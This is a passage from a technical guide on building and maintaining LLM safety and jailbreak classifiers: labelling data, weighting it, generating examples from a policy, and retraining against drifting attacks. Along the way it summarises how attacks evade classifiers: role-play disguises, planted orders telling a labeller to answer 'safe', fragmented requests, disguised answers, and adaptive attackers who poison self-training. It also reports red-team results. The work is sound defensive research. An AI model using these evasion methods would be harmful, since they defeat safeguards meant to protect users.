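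joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises a later method from Google. A language model labels a large pool, and a program clusters the results and finds regions where "harmful" and "safe" labels overlap. Experts label the confusing cases, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. The summary reports up to 10,000 times less training data with equal or better quality. This concentrates expert time on real disputes. But a disguise that fools the language model every time produces a cluster labelled "safe" throughout, which has no overlap and attracts no expert.

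#### Skipping texts that look safe

Selection can also work in reverse, with people reading everything except the texts a detector scores as clearly safe. For part of their dataset, Lin and colleagues collected 7,599 queries and ran them through Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They labelled the 4,668 with the lowest scores non-toxic without reading them, which saved about 60% of the work.

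At its recommended threshold, the same detector caught only 2.7% of the toxic queries, but its very low scores were still informative. In a trial, the filter's cut-off wrongly passed one of 48 toxic queries. With so few cases, the true share could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Lin and colleagues also evaluated classifiers only on the queries that people had read, so toxic queries the filter missed could not lower any classifier's results.

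A developer can copy this method but also have people read a random sample of the low-scoring texts. Otherwise, the method saves work by leaving unread the texts that include most of the adversarial and novel prompts.

### Labelling the remainder with a language model

A language model can label the whole remainder, including texts with very low similarity to the templates. The developer gives it the content policy and one text at a time, and asks which label the policy requires. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that a conventional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. A written policy can mention identity theft even if no template does, so this method can find harms the templates don't cover.

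gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models that OpenAI trained for this purpose, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the moderation test set that Markov and colleagues released. On ToxicChat, the scores were 79.3% for the larger model and 79.9% for the smaller.

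A harder internal test requires a model to apply several policies to each text and get every one right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller for 43.6%. This measure is strict, since with five policies and independent errors, 46% overall would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. These figures date from October 2025, and newer models may do better.

OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, and that the models take a lot of time and computation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's statement that safety reasoning took up to 16% of its computing power in some recent launches. Labelling a pool takes much less computation than screening live traffic because the model reads each text only once. If the policy is 1,000 tokens long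 and the average prompt is 200, labelling the 99,000 unlabelled prompts takes about 119 million tokens of input, plus whatever reasoning the model writes.

Qiao and colleagues reduced the cost of labelling ads by sending the language model only one from each group of similar ads. However, copying a label to the rest of a group reintroduces the errors of labelling by similarity. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines. A developer who did this with a classifier trained on similarity labels would send the language model mostly content that the templates had already found.

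#### What the labels would add

The table applies a language model with invented detection rates to the remainder of the invented pool.

| Group | Harmful prompts in the remainder | Caught by the language model | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 360 | 342 (95%) | 70% | 98.5% |
| Atypical | 420 | 357 (85%) | 16% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial | 240 | 120 (50%) | 4% | 52% |
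| Novel | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0% | 70% |

This would remove much of the coverage bias. But if the model also flags 1% of the safe prompts, it adds 979 false labels to 854 correct ones, so more than half of the new harmful labels are wrong. People should therefore check the flagged prompts. They would read about two prompts for each harmful one they found, compared with 93 in a random sample of the remainder.

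#### Blind spots of the labeller

Checking the flagged prompts doesn't help with the 216 harmful ones the model missed, of which 120 are adversarial. A request disguised to get past one language model may well get past another. Some prompts also contain instructions that the labeller could follow instead of its own, such as an order to answer "safe".

OpenAI tested a related weakness in chat, where a user tried to make the model output a phrase that the operator had told it not to output. The larger safeguard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%. The test involved no labelling, and OpenAI advises against using these models for chat. It is still relevant because every text in a pool also comes from someone the developer has no reason to trust.

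Labels are also likely to be less accurate in some languages. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. That test doesn't measure moderation either, but a developer with Yoruba texts in the pool should check a sample of their labels before relying on them.

The model's written reasoning can help a reviewer understand a label, but OpenAI warns that it may refer to rules that are not in the policy. A second model of a different type is a better check. Kumar and colleagues used separate models to label training data and to evaluate the result, because models with the same structure can miss the same cases.

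Markov and colleagues describe a check that uses only the existing labels. They split the training data in half, train a classifier on each half, and use it to score the other half. They flag texts where the classifier's prediction differs from the existing label, then audit a random portion of these. If more than 30% of the audited texts have wrong labels, people relabel all the flagged texts. This check finds scattered mistakes better than systematic ones. If a language model labels every role-play prompt safe, both halves contain the same error and both classifiers learn it.

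### Weighting the labels

A developer can give more weight to the harmful texts already labelled instead of finding new ones. In the invented pool, a weight of 25 for each labelled adversarial prompt restored that group's share of the harmful class. The field of learning from positive and unlabelled data extends this idea to the rest of the pool. It deals with data in which some members of one class are labelled and everything else could belong to either class.

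Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, consider the case where some positive examples are more likely to get a label than others. Their central quantity is the propensity, which here is the chance that a harmful text *x* gets labelled:

$$e(x)=\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid\text{harmful},\,x)$$

If a labelled text has a propensity of 0.25, it represents about four harmful texts, three of which are in the remainder. It should therefore have a weight of 4 as a harmful example. If the developer treats the whole remainder as safe, the other three are also in the training data with the wrong label. To cancel their effect, the method adds a copy of the labelled text as a safe example with a weight of −3. In general, a labelled text *x* with propensity *e*(*x*) has a weight of 1/*e*(*x*) as a harmful example and 1 − 1/*e*(*x*) as a safe one.

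Why this works is clear from a single harmful text. Let *δ*₁ be the cost of the classifier's prediction if the text counts as harmful, and *δ*₀ the cost if it counts as safe. The text gets a label with probability *e*, and the developer uses an estimate *ê* to set the weights. Its average cost in training is

$$e\left[\frac{1}{\hat e}\,\delta_1+\left(1-\frac{1}{\hat e}\right)\delta_0\right]+(1-e)\,\delta_0=\frac{e}{\hat e}\,\delta_1+\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right)\delta_0$$

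If the estimate is right, this equals *δ*₁, so on average the text counts as harmful whether or not it gets a label. If the true propensity is 0.04 and the developer assumes 0.40, it counts as only one tenth harmful and nine tenths safe. Safe texts need no correction, because the theory assumes they never get a harmful label.

#### Why a hard threshold defeats the method

With a fixed threshold, the propensity *e* of a text is either 1 or 0. Texts at or above the threshold always get a label, so their weight is 1 and weighting has no effect on them. For a harmful text below the threshold, *e* is 0. The formula gives *δ*₀ whatever estimate of *e* the developer uses, so training counts the text as entirely safe. The weight 1/*e* would be infinite, but there is no labelled text to apply it to.

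The weight of 25 for adversarial prompts doesn't avoid this, because it is based on the group's average labelling rate of 4%. The ten prompts most like the templates have a propensity of 1, and the other 240 have a propensity of 0.

Bekker and colleagues also propose estimating unknown propensities by alternately training a classifier and a propensity model. The method assumes that a text's chance of being labelled depends on fewer of its features than its harmfulness does. That assumption is hard to defend when the similarity score is computed from the whole text, and no estimate can help where the true propensity is zero.

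#### Labelling a random share

The developer can remove the zero propensities by having people label a random sample of the remainder. With a 2% sample, every harmful text below the threshold has a propensity of 0.02 and a weight of 50. In the invented pool, people would read 1,980 prompts and find about 21 harmful ones, of which about five would be adversarial and one novel. These 21 would represent all 1,070 harmful prompts in the remainder. The propensities are exact because the developer chose them.

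The drawback is high variance. The weighted number of harmful prompts has a mean of 1,070 and a standard deviation of about 229. For adversarial prompts, the mean is 240 and the standard deviation is 108. The sample has a 36% chance of containing no novel prompts, and if it contains only one, that prompt represents the whole group. Labelling 10% lowers the weight to 10 and the standard deviation for harmful prompts to 98, but people have to read 9,900 prompts.

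Each labelling error also counts 50 times. If annotators wrongly flag 0.5% of the safe prompts, the sample will contain about ten false positives alongside its 21 harmful prompts. As in the audit, checking the flagged prompts a second time removes most of these.

The negative weights can also destabilise training. A harmful prompt from the 2% sample has a weight of 50 as a harmful example and −49 as a safe one. With the usual logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, raising the prompt's predicted probability of harm from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers its loss from about −225 to −338. The loss can fall without limit, so a flexible classifier reduces it more by memorising 21 prompts than by learning from the rest.

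A simpler option avoids negative weights. People labelled the whole 2% sample, so its safe prompts have reliable labels too. The developer can give every prompt in the sample a weight of 50, keep the similarity-labelled prompts at a weight of 1, and leave the other 97,020 prompts out of training. This loses many safe examples but no longer treats unread prompts as safe.

As in the audit, the sampling rate can differ between bands, as long as it is known and never zero. Suppose people read 20% of the prompts between 0.65 and 0.80 and 1% of those below 0.65. They read about 1,530 prompts, fewer than before, and find about 108 harmful ones instead of 21. The weights are 5 in the upper band and 100 in the lower, so the few harmful prompts found in the lower band have even more influence.

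The methods can be combined because each covers a different part of the remainder. The table gives the labour for the invented pool where a figure is available.

| Method | Group reached | Labour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending labels to neighbours | Atypical texts close to labelled ones | Hand labels to set and check the radii | Harmless texts on the same topic get harmful labels |
| People label high-scoring texts | Plain and atypical texts | Five or six prompts read per harmful one | Low-scoring texts never get a label |
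| People label uncertain and diverse texts | Texts near the classifier's boundary and in small clusters | Usually thousands of labels per round | Harmful texts that the classifier confidently calls safe stay hidden |
| A language model labels the remainder | All groups, including novel harms the policy mentions | About two flagged prompts checked per harmful one, plus computing costs | Disguises that fool the labeller get safe labels |
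| People label a random share, with weights | All groups, in proportion to their size | About 93 prompts read per harmful one | A few texts, or a few errors, dominate training |

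## Adding inputs the pool does not contain and keeping the set current

A developer who needs texts that the pool lacks can generate them with a language model, add other datasets, or collect new attacks as they appear.

### Writing examples from a policy

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published a detailed account of training safety classifiers on generated text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe these steps:

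1. Write one list of harmful kinds of content and one of harmless kinds. Together they form the "constitution" in the method's name.
2. Have a language model write prompts for every kind, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Anthropic uses a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse.
3. Have a language model remove any refusals from the results.
4. Vary the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the accompanying instructions and applying known disguises, alone or in combination.
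5. Describe known jailbreaks to the model and ask it for new ones, including long texts and attacks spread over several turns of conversation.
6. Add large collections of ordinary harmless texts and train the classifier.

Each text gets its label from the kind of content it illustrates, not from its similarity to existing templates. Step 2 can cover harms that no user has asked about yet, and steps 4 and 5 add unusual wording and disguises.

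The harmless list serves the same purpose as safe templates. For a chemical weapons classifier, it includes school chemistry and cosmetics. It also includes harmless subjects described in phrases from the harmful list, such as scaling up agricultural production or developing a release system for software. Sharma and colleagues found that adding such a list significantly improved the classifier.

Generated texts can easily get the wrong label. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that when a language model is asked for "unsafe" examples, its output reflects the model's built-in safety criteria, not the developer's policy. The texts are often harmless, and training on them as unsafe examples leads to over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a generated attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a model that doesn't refuse. They also checked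 whether disguising their test prompts had changed the meaning, by comparing a model's answers to the plain and disguised versions and dropping prompts whose answers had too little in common.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open language models to write examples, so no single model's habits dominate. Each model writes risky examples together with harmless ones that are hard to tell apart from them. Later stages build on existing examples, add languages and verify the results.

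### How well the generated data worked

Anthropic has tested three main versions of its classifiers, and their results are easy to confuse.

| Version | Test | Result | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | People attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Refused about 44% |
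| Improved version, 2025 | Prepared attacks with disguises absent from training | Blocked over 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
| Production version, 2026 | People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | Flagged 0.05% |

The prototype resisted human attackers, but it also refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The improved version was practical to deploy, but Sharma and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of attacks, not against people who could study its responses and try again. They also used their jailbreak dataset to help set its thresholds, so the 95% figure may slightly overstate its performance. The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

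Sharma and colleagues' experiments support generating varied data. Classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate when they were trained on more data, and generally also when the data were varied in more ways.

The 2026 version produces its data the same way but changes the classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that got past the older design. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text. The other makes the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless without the prompt. Adding more example answers can't solve the second problem, because the answer alone doesn't contain enough information to label it. The new classifier therefore reads each response together with its prompt. A developer who labels responses by similarity has the same problem and may need to embed the whole exchange.

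Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the newer one, which reads whole exchanges. At the older design's rate, the second test would have found about four, so the difference could be chance. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on an intermediate version that worked across the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

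Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% flag rate with the earlier figure of 0.38%. However, the older design flagged only 0.073% in their comparison, so the redesign explains little of that drop.

Neither project compares generated data with the same number of labelled real prompts. The results show that generated data can train a strong classifier for a narrow field such as chemical weapons. They are weaker evidence that it can do so for a general content policy, which covers many more subjects.

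### Generated examples that repeat the old gap

If a developer asks a language model for 50 variations on each of 200 templates, most of the 10,000 new harmful texts will resemble the templates, which already had good coverage. Language models tend to write typical examples even without templates. *BARRED* (2026) counters this by dividing the task into dimensions and sampling across each one. For a safety classifier, the dimensions could be the kind of harm, the language and the form of the text. Twelve harms, four languages and five forms make 240 combinations, so ten texts for each would give 2,400 examples.

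To check whether a generated set repeats the gap, the developer can score each generated text against the old templates and compare the distribution of scores with that of harmful texts from the audit, weighted by their sampling rates. The table uses the invented pool and two invented generated sets.

| Similarity to the closest template | Harmful prompts in the pool | Variations on the templates | Texts written from the policy |
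|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | 46.5% | 81% | 38% |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 25.6% | 17% | 34% |
| Below 0.65 | 27.9% | 2% | 28% |

Of a thousand variations on the templates, only 20 would fall in the lowest band, which contains 558 of the pool's harmful prompts. The texts written from the policy match the pool's distribution much more closely.

A similar distribution is necessary but not sufficient. The low-scoring texts could be harmless, or they could all concern one unusual harm while the pool's low-scoring prompts concern twenty others. People should therefore read a sample. The developer can also run the comparison in the other direction, by taking each harmful prompt that the audit found below the threshold and measuring its similarity to the closest generated text:

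$$s_G(x)=\max_{g\in G}\cos\bigl(E(x),E(g)\bigr)$$

*G* is the generated set and *x* is a real harmful prompt. If the policy-based set has higher values than a set of template variations of the same size, it is closer to the texts the old labels missed.

No published study appears to have tested this check. The audit found only seven harmful prompts in the lowest band, which is enough for a developer to detect a large mismatch but not a small one.

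Developers commonly discard generated texts that look off-topic, but discarding those that score below 0.80 would defeat the purpose of generating them. The policy-based set would lose 62% of its texts, including all those in the two lower bands.

### Adding and removing training sources

Other people's datasets can also fill gaps. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) recorded how a small classifier changed as they added and removed public data. The classifier detects jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions inserted to take control of a language model). Its final version combines three neural networks with about 47 million parameters in total.

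The first version of the classifier did well on data like its training set, but its F1 on an unseen dataset was only 0.46. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training texts that don't hold elsewhere. Adding datasets with more languages, more attack techniques and subtler wording raised F1 on the unseen data to 0.87 with the same network. Stronger regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, raised F1 by only 0.048 without changing the data.

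F1 fell by about 0.16 when Neves and colleagues dropped several datasets after a licence check. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023.

However, adding sources didn't always help. On a separate test of 50 texts, the third revision scored 0.87, while the fourth, which added four more attack datasets, scored 0.74. With so few texts, a handful of decisions can produce a difference of this size.

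Neves and colleagues also added safe prompts structured like attacks, such as short commands, requests for a fixed output format and harmless role-play. The first version to include them scored 0.84 on the 50 texts. But the team also changed how it selected the final model for that version, and the origin of the previous version is uncertain, so the effect of the safe prompts alone is unknown.

The final GuardNet reached an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 texts, but a language model wrote those texts and may have reproduced attacks from the training data. On 200 unseen prompts, half of them harmful, its F1 was 0.71, even at the threshold that worked best on those prompts. A classifier that flags everything would score 0.67, and GuardNet flagged 53% of the safe prompts. The evidence that varied data matter therefore comes mostly from the early versions, and the company that develops the system produced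 it.

A developer who records the source of every training text can measure such losses in advance by withholding one source at a time, as in the audit.

### Turning red-team findings into templates

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find weaknesses. A harmful prompt that gets past the classifier during red teaming is a natural candidate for a new template.

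The first step is to check whether the classifier was at fault. In Anthropic's 2025 test, one report seemed to contain an attack that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through, which a new template would not have fixed.

A disguise can also dominate the template's embedding. In the dilution model from earlier, suppose a request has a weight of 0.2 and the role-play around it has 0.8. A harmless question in the same role-play, at right angles to the request, would have a similarity to the template of

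$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2^2+0.8^2}\approx 0.94$$

The rule would label that question harmful at any threshold considered so far. To prevent this, the developer can put several harmful and several harmless requests into the same disguise, add them as harmful and safe templates, and use the difference score.

Some findings should stay out of training so the developer can test on them. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their classifiers only on attacks by people whose attacks were not in the training data. Splitting by person is stricter than splitting at random because one attacker's prompts often share wording and tricks.

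The cycle of attack and repair can also run automatically. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), one model writes prompts meant to get past a classifier, and the prompts the classifier gets wrong are added to its training data. This finds weaknesses faster than people do, but only among attacks the generating model can produce.

Fixing known failures doesn't always fix related ones. When Sharma and colleagues tried to use successful attacks to train harmful behaviour out of language models, the improvement didn't spread reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. The experiment was preliminary and tested the models themselves, not classifiers.

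### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Variations on old templates add little, but those on a newly discovered attack can cover a region that had no examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection can be gained from a few observed attacks.

They used six known attack methods. For each observed attack, a language model summarised the strategy and then wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per method. Five defences used the results:

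- fine-tuning a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on the attacks and ordinary prompts
- training a logistic classifier on their embeddings
- showing the guard model the five most similar attacks each time it judges a prompt
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks
- having a language model write an instruction to append to every user's prompt

Peng and colleagues tested each defence on new requests that used the same methods and on altered versions of the methods, such as ones using a different encoding. With one observed example per method, the fine-tuned guard reduced the success rate of the same methods by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three protected language models. Text patterns also worked well on the same methods, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the fine-tuned guard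 did.

The embedding classifier's weakness matters for similarity labelling because both depend on fixed embeddings. If a new disguise moves a prompt to another part of the embedding space, variants of the old disguise may help little.

The fine-tuned guard let about 12% of attacks succeed across both tests when trained without variants, and about 1.3% when trained with variants from 1,000 attempts per method. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed attacks to make both training sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced successful attacks by about 40%, though the trend across the models in between was uneven.

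Every defence refused more ordinary prompts than before, but the fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more. This result may look better than it should because the guard was trained on prompts from WildChat, the same collection of chatbot conversations that the test prompts came from.

All the altered attacks belong to families the defences had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how the defences would handle a seventh family. The attacks were also fixed in advance, but someone who knew how the variants were made could look for a disguise they don't cover.

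### Attacks over ten months

Attacks change even when no one is trying to defeat a particular classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this change using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. Around 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums, and the team checked them by hand. They built the other 3,000 from 76 attack texts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten of these texts, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each.

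A detector trained on the first month's labels missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then tried self-training, in which they retrained the detector each week on everything collected so far, using its own labels for the new prompts.

At a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed and how the improvement depended on the conditions. False-alarm rates differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

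| Conditions | False-alarm rate | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One month, but only the most uncertain half of the new prompts | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% | not reported |
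| One month, but training only a final layer on a fixed language model | 1% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In the last two rows, the detector did slightly worse after retraining on its own labels than with no retraining. Prompts the detector is uncertain about are useful when people label them, but the detector's own labels for them are the most likely to be wrong. The last row used a small classifier trained on fixed embeddings, which did very well with correct labels, so developers who use this set-up can't assume that self-labelling will also help. Piet and colleagues repeated only the experiment in the first row, so small differences in the other rows may be due to chance.

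The data also suit self-labelling. Each of the 76 texts from the website appears about 39 times on average, so a detector that recognises a new one early has many near-copies to learn from. And at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags fewer than 20 benign prompts.

#### A monitor that tests effects

The same project built a separate monitor that looks at what a suspicious prompt does, not at how it is worded:

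1. Let the language model answer the prompt, and continue only if a moderation service judges the answer harmful.
2. Have another language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the surrounding text and send the results to a test model.
4. Report a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

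The test model should refuse most of the new requests unless the surrounding text is a jailbreak, in which case it answers them regardless of the jailbreak's wording.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. The monitor did better than the detector on attacks unlike anything in the data. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods that generate attack text. Among the attacks that drew harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% from one method and 79% from the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

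On the original data, the monitor caught 75% of the detector's misses that led to harmful answers. The published percentages are consistent with only seven misses in total, of which the monitor caught three. The monitor's main weakness is that it tests for reusable jailbreaks, so a disguise that works for only one request fails step 3. It also can't find an attack until that attack has succeeded once.

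### When a classifier's own labels are enough

Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly. This week's new jailbreaks are then similar enough to last week's that the classifier labels most of them correctly, and training on them prepares it for the next small change. In terms of the expansion theory, each week's attacks have correctly labelled neighbours.

A sudden break removes those neighbours. The retrained detector caught only 288 of the 2,800 prompts in the test of automated attacks. If all 2,800 had arrived in one week, self-labelling would have added the 2,512 that the detector missed to the training data as safe. Nearly 90% of the new labels would have been wrong, and Lang and colleagues' theorem no longer applies once more than half are wrong.

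Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An adaptive attacker can deliberately cause a break by trying disguises until one gets through and then using it repeatedly. Each success would enter the training data as a safe example. The attackers in Anthropic's tests adapted by looking for weak points elsewhere when familiar jailbreaks failed.

The first month's labels were also correct and covered all the prompts in the data. A classifier trained on similarity labels already misses disguised and novel prompts, so its own labels would probably be wrong most often for those. Running the old similarity rule on each week's traffic doesn't help either, because the templates stay the same. It is safer to have people label an initial sample that includes low-scoring texts before relying on self-labelling.

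### A maintenance routine

No study has tested a complete routine for similarity-labelled data. The following one combines the methods above, and its intervals are only starting points.

1. Every week, collect new attacks from user reports, red teaming, a monitor of harmful effects and a random sample of traffic. Have people label them. Attacks that the classifier flagged are not enough, since they contain none of its misses.
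2. Run the current classifier on these attacks before any of them enter the training data, and count the misses.
3. If misses remain rare, retrain on all the old data plus the new texts. Use the classifier's own labels only for ordinary traffic that people haven't labelled, and keep anything that resembles a recent miss out of training until someone has read it.
4. Before releasing the new version, test it on old attacks, recent attacks, ordinary traffic and safe prompts that look like attacks. A classifier can improve overall and still become worse at one kind of attack.
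5. Every few months, repeat the audit with a fresh random sample, and look for new clusters far from every template.

How many misses should cause alarm depends on the sample. With 100 recent attacks and a miss rate of 0.2%, the chance of two or more misses is about 2%. That chance rises to about 98% at a miss rate of 5.5%, which the fixed detector reached after nine months. Two misses in 100 are therefore a reasonable trigger for alarm, provided that the attacks are independent, so a hundred copies of one jailbreak count as a single attack.

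| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more misses among 100 varied recent attacks | Group the misses by disguise and kind of harm, write templates for each group, generate variants and retrain |
| One successful attack unlike any template | Stop self-labelling similar texts, add the attack and variants with several requests, then search past traffic for more |
| A growing cluster far from every template | Read a random sample, then add harmful or safe templates as needed |
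| A new language, product or group of users | Label a random sample by hand and check the thresholds before using the old templates |
| A change in the content policy | Relabel affected texts, write templates for new categories and retire those the policy no longer supports |
| More false alarms on one topic or form of text | Add safe templates with the same topic or form, or rewrite the harmful ones that match too much |
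| A new encoder | Embed everything again and set new thresholds |

Each new template can also change the labels of old texts, so the developer should rerun the similarity rule on the whole pool and have people check a sample of the changed labels. The developer should also record which attack each generated variant came from, so that if the attack turns out to be mislabelled, they can remove all its variants at once.

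The routine repairs most gaps only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues point out that this is reasonable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. If a single answer could cause great harm, the classifier must be trained on broad generated data and tested rigorously before release, and the system needs other safeguards against attacks the classifier still misses.
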